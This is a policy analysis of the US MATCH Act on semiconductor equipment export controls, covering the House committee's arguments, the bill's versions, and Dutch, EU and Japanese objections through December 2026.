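Zhang, citing Reuters, wrote that Dassen also told reporters the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. He warned that Chinese companies might become quicker to copy Western machines illegally. Other critics of the bill have argued that if ASML stopped maintaining its machines, Chinese chipmakers could take them apart, modify them and build their own.

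There is a sound commercial reason to expect some acceleration. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine. If it can't buy from ASML, the Chinese machine is its only choice, and the machine's maker gains a customer who will pay for it and report its faults.

The House Select Committee on the CCP answered that China was already trying about as hard as it could to build its own chipmaking tools. A Chinese government plan from 2015, years before the broad American controls, called for domestically made immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee estimated the three rounds of China's main state chip fund at $100 billion, on top of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. It added that Chinese toolmakers might be unable to absorb more funding.

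But money is only part of ASML's argument. Chinese toolmakers might gain little from more state funding but a great deal from more customers. The committee expected a broad ban to leave them with fewer busy fabs to learn in. For both this claim and the claim about absorbing money, it cited a single study, published in March 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study predates the American country-wide controls of October 2022, so it could not have measured how Chinese toolmakers responded to them.

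The market figures don't settle the matter either. The committee cited growth from 2020 to 2023, but most of that period came before the October 2022 controls. Without figures for each year, we can't tell whether growth sped up afterwards.

China had made much less progress in lithography. It missed the 2025 target. When the report appeared, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV machine, though SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. McGuire told Congress that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a technology that reached the market in 2004. He also cited ASML's chief executive, who had estimated that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines.

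Chinese fabs had owned ASML machines for years without anyone in China managing to reproduce them commercially, which is a reason to doubt that copying would be quick. McGuire attributed this to the extraordinary difficulty of making the parts. A DUV machine's lenses are made from rare crystals, and a flaw the size of a bacterium would spoil the image. Taking a machine apart doesn't show an engineer how to make the lenses. Still, Chinese companies had less reason to copy the machines while they could buy them, so their past failure doesn't reliably predict what they would do under a full ban.

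The committee's plan also has a gap, because fabs that qualified for its suggested servicing exception for legacy production would stay busy, and Chinese toolmakers could keep learning in them, at least with machines for older chips. By the count McGuire cited, almost 60% of the mature-chip fabs (28 nm or older nodes) that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Ending all servicing would limit the toolmakers' learning more, but it would also disrupt more of the ordinary chip supply.

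Restricting components looks more promising because it affects Chinese toolmakers directly, regardless of how busy the fabs are. American rules already block parts for most of the major Chinese toolmakers. But the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and toolmakers often design machines to accept parts from several vendors, so a Chinese company that loses an American pump or power supply can often fit a Japanese one. McGuire considered this a significant loophole. A joint American and Japanese ban would close it, though Chinese parts makers would then gain captive customers too.

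McGuire's strongest evidence that controls have slowed China is about chips, not the machines that make them. He judged that China's most advanced logic production was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. He worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and endorsed every recommendation in the report, so he is not a neutral judge of the policy. A wider gap in chips is also compatible with ASML's warning, because controls could hold back Chinese chipmakers for a decade while giving Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to catch up eventually.

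### Chinese revenue and research spending

Toolmakers pay for research out of their earnings, so losing sales to China could slow work on the next generation of machines. Discussion of the MATCH Act's effect on ASML has usually focused on $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk, according to IO+.

The committee answered that demand would move elsewhere, and it quoted remarks from late 2022 by the heads of ASML and KLA. These only partly support its answer. Peter Wennink of ASML was discussing whether the company could still meet its 2030 growth targets, so his claim was about the long run.

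The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Rick Wallace of KLA briefly in the main text of its report, but his full answer, printed in a footnote, is more guarded. Asked about investment in Chinese fabs after the new American controls, he first said that KLA would not provide much insight on the subject. He then said customers were working out whether their plans in China had a long-term future, and would move the investment if they decided against those plans.

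That reasoning works for a multinational chipmaker that can choose between countries, but much less well for state-owned Chinese companies, which by 2024 supplied 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue. Beijing is paying for those fabs because it wants them in China, so it would not build them elsewhere. Some of the demand for tools would still move abroad if China had to import the chips it could no longer make. But if Washington also barred sales of those chips to China, as the committee wanted for advanced ones, most of that demand would disappear.

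The AI boom gives the committee a better argument than either executive did. Applied's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $10.41 billion, up 53% from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, credited AI, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Revenue for the full fiscal year rose 21% to a record $34.45 billion, according to 권's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). Applied also returned $4.75 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It could therefore absorb a sizeable loss before it had to cut research, if its managers and investors accepted smaller payouts.

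These results include Applied's Chinese sales, so they don't show how the company would do without them. By a rough calculation, a toolmaker that lost a fifth of its revenue, about the share ASML expected from China in 2026, would need its remaining business to grow 25% to make up the loss. At Applied's latest annual growth rate, that would take a little over a year. A toolmaker that lost 40%, close to the five toolmakers' average share of revenue from China in 2024, would need 67% growth, which would take between two and three years at the same rate.

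Those estimates depend on the boom continuing. In 2023, Chinese orders helped the toolmakers through a slump elsewhere. A ban would remove that support, and research budgets would come under the most pressure in the next downturn.

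## The Dutch and Japanese governments and the MATCH Act

Two of the five toolmakers export from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own licensing systems. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Dutch and Japanese ambassadors about this in October 2024, a month before they opened their inquiry. Both countries already had export controls by then, but these were less restrictive than the American ones on sales to listed companies.

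### The American claim over foreign machines

If the allies refused to go further, the committee wanted BIS to use the foreign direct product rule, which as written covers almost any tool that contains a chip. BIS wouldn't need a new law, because it wrote the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands itself and could withdraw it.

One argument for doing so is fairness. If an American company loses an order because of a listing, US security doesn't benefit when the buyer gets a similar machine from Japan. The threat might also work without BIS carrying it out, since an allied government has less reason to protect its companies' sales to China if Washington can stop them anyway.

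One objection is that the US claim to a say over a machine depends very little on how much of the machine is American. A single chip in a power supply would be enough, even if a Taiwanese company designed and made the chip. By the same reasoning, the Netherlands could claim a say over every chip printed on an ASML machine, including most of the advanced chips that American companies sell, and Washington would be unlikely to accept that.

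A second objection is that foreign toolmakers would respond by removing American parts. This would not help them much under the present rule, because they would also have to avoid every chip made with American equipment. The objection is stronger if the United States relies on its control of important components. ASML would find those hard to replace, because its light-source business, Cymer, is based in San Diego. Tokyo Electron may find this easier, since it could buy many parts from Japanese suppliers.

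BIS can fine a foreign company that does business in America, but it would need help from the Dutch and Japanese governments to check what leaves their ports and who services which machine. The two governments might be reluctant to give that help after losing an argument over sovereignty.

### From the report to the bill

The committee had wanted to widen BIS's new rule on majority-owned affiliates of listed companies. Instead, BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025, under a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The exchange showed that Beijing could get an American control lifted, at least for a time, by threatening supplies that American industry needed. It also gave the committee's allies in Congress a reason to write controls into law, where an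 administration could not trade them away so easily.

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) lists Moolenaar first among the original cosponsors, who came from both parties. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate version. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also sponsored it, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026).

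The senators said they wanted to stop the United States and its partners from selling adversaries "chokepoint" tools, which those adversaries cannot build themselves. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, also presented the bill as a way to put American companies on an equal footing with foreign competitors and to close loopholes in servicing and in lists of named buyers.

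### Which tools and fabs the bill covers

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) combines country-wide and entity-based controls. The country-wide controls cover any tool or component that China and a few other adversaries do not produce "in high volume" and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They automatically include all immersion DUV machines, regardless of alignment accuracy, and certain etching and deposition tools. Everything in BIS's control-list category 3B993 is also presumed to be covered. BIS uses that category for tools it restricts for particular fabs rather than for all of China.

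The entity-based part is stricter and would block almost any item that the United States can claim jurisdiction over, including foreign goods containing a single chip. It applies to advanced fabs in China and to any facility connected with SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. A past owner, a joint venture or a research agreement would be enough of a connection. This addresses the committee's complaint that new companies escape the lists, but it could cover a fab whose only link to Huawei ended years ago.

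Both parts exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies based outside China and the other adversary countries, as long as those companies continue to own and run them. The whole law would expire after five years.

The procedure sets a deadline for diplomacy. Within 60 days, American agencies would list the tools and fabs and start asking allied governments to control them. After 150 days, the agencies would have to certify that every allied country that makes such tools had equivalent controls, or name the ones that did not. An ally's rules could differ from the American ones if they had "the same practical effect." BIS would have to apply American controls to exports by companies from the named countries. It would lift those controls once a country complied and restore them if the country later weakened its rules.

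BIS can already claim jurisdiction over allied tools but has chosen not to use most of that power. The MATCH Act would require BIS to use it against allies that failed to comply, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. This duty is the main change from existing law.

### A softer version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). For that meeting Baumgartner had offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which was milder in several ways. The terms reported in December resemble it on servicing but go back to the original deadline:

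| | As introduced | Baumgartner's April substitute | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Tool sales to covered fabs under allied rules | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing tools in covered fabs | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required | US permission required |

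Faisal (2026) reported the December terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* and wrote that negotiators had softened an outright servicing ban.

The change to servicing could determine how much effect the law has in its first years. Chinese fabs depend on ASML's upkeep, so a ban on servicing would threaten existing production. Under a licence requirement, the administration of the day could refuse every request or approve most of them, as BIS did when the two unnamed toolmakers applied to supply SMIC.

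Baumgartner's substitute is also unclear about how strictly BIS should review servicing applications. One clause would have the agencies certify that they review these applications "under the same standard". That could mean the previous clause's presumption of denial for exports, or only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike. ASML's service business in China could depend on which reading BIS chose.

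The substitute narrows the list of tools too. It no longer explicitly lists all immersion machines, although it still covers lithography equipment in category 3B993, with one of the technical limits removed. The other tools in that category are no longer covered automatically. For example, a deep-hole etcher of the kind that BIS took off its country-wide list in 2024 would be barred from all of China only if the agencies found that it met the general chokepoint test. The substitute also narrows the links that bring a fab under the stricter controls, and it no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong.

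In return, American companies got more protection. Baumgartner added a clause under which the law was not to be read as requiring controls on them that allied controls did not match in practice. He also proposed that BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for ignoring them.

### How much of the report is in the bill

The bill's chokepoint test is close to the report's second recommendation. The committee would have made exceptions for tools that a Chinese company already made in substantial quantity and at comparable quality, and the bill uses nearly the same test to decide what to control. The report and the bill would both also restrict components, name CXMT as a target, and rely on American jurisdiction if diplomacy fails. The substitute also takes up the committee's proposed guidance on servicing by mentioning General Prohibition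 10, the American rule against dealing with goods while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The bill differs from the committee's recommendations in large ways, though. It has no wafer-size test and leaves out the ban on using Chinese tools in fabs elsewhere, the tariffs, the extra money for BIS and the whistleblower rewards. It defines covered fabs by advanced chips and company ties, while the committee wanted to list any company making logic chips at 45 nm or below.

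The bill might go further than the report in one respect, because its general test depends on whether China can build a tool, regardless of which chips the tool makes. Officials could therefore ban a machine used only for legacy chips if no Chinese company made a good equivalent. The law's breadth would depend heavily on what officials counted as "comparable" and "high volume".

Moolenaar's sponsorship connects the two documents but doesn't show that the report led to the bill. The bill as introduced does not mention the report, and American officials had already been pressing the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools for years.

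### The Dutch and European response

The allied objections of 2026 were responses to the bill, not to the 2025 report. The Dutch tried private persuasion first. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma's trip to Washington in June was the cabinet's second visit about the bill in a short time. He left the talks mainly irritated by the attempt to force other countries to act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

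By November the Dutch government was objecting in public. It formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It also told Politico that this kind of US control over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

The Dutch parliament then called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026)). The motion passed with broad support, and parliament's foreign trade committee followed it with a letter to Congress, an unusual step between legislatures. In it, the members warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion and called semiconductors the clearest example of how Europe and the United States depend on each other (Nieuws.nl's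 *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)). They also argued that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, beside French President Emmanuel Macron (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). Two days later he announced that his cabinet would also write to Congress. He added that existing rules and agreements made the bill unnecessary, and that Europe should decide its own economic future (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

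The claim that the bill is unnecessary is weaker than the sovereignty argument. Under the Dutch rules, Chinese buyers turned to older immersion machines, and ASML went on selling to restricted companies. Existing rules are enough only if the aim is to keep the best machines out of China, and the bill's sponsors want more than that. The sovereignty argument doesn't depend on how well the existing rules work, because someone who thinks the Dutch controls are too weak can still think the Dutch should be the ones to change them.

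The European Commission and EU trade ministers also objected. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that allies must settle export controls by consultation and that one ally should not impose its rules on the rest. A senior European official said that when the EU raised the matter with the White House, the White House replied that Congress was acting on its own. That left the Europeans bargaining with legislators, which may be why the Dutch were writing to them. Ricketts still maintained that blocking the tools was necessary to hold back China's domestic chip industry.

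According to 葉, JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML expected about twice that share of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the bank seems to have assumed that ASML would keep some of its Chinese sales or replace them with sales elsewhere.

### Japan and China

Japan has at least as much reason to worry as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron was the toolmaker most dependent on China in 2024, and the bill covers etching and deposition tools as well as lithography. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also names the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. But coverage of the dispute has focused on ASML and the Dutch, and the Japanese government's position on the bill is unclear.

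Under the House texts, a country that adopted equivalent controls would be exempt from the American controls on its exports, even if another ally refused to do the same. Japan could therefore act without the Netherlands and keep licensing Tokyo Electron's exports itself, although it would have to refuse many of the sales it now allows. If Japan acted alone, the Dutch government would lose some of its bargaining power.

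In July, Congress moved to put the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The complaint is self-interested, but the rare-earth dispute of 2025 makes it somewhat more credible. China could retaliate against Dutch and Japanese companies for a policy that their own governments had opposed.

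### The defence bill

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its sponsors were relying on the National Defense Authorization Act to carry it, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the three measures to that bill. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already consented and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Bloomberg expected the text within days, and Congress was aiming for a final vote before the holiday recess.

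Attaching the bill to the defence package made it much more likely to pass, because members who disliked it would have to vote against the whole package to stop it. Passage was still not certain, since in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure on AI chips removed from that year's defence bill. The details of the MATCH Act, including the servicing standard and the definition of a covered tool, remained open until the text came out.

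The AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion measures, would partly address the complaint by ASML's Roger Dassen about China's imports of advanced chips. It would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. It would leave in place the case-by-case licensing of the H200, which is one generation older, though Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under those licences. The guaranteed chip ban is also much shorter than the five years for which the House drafts would control the machines.
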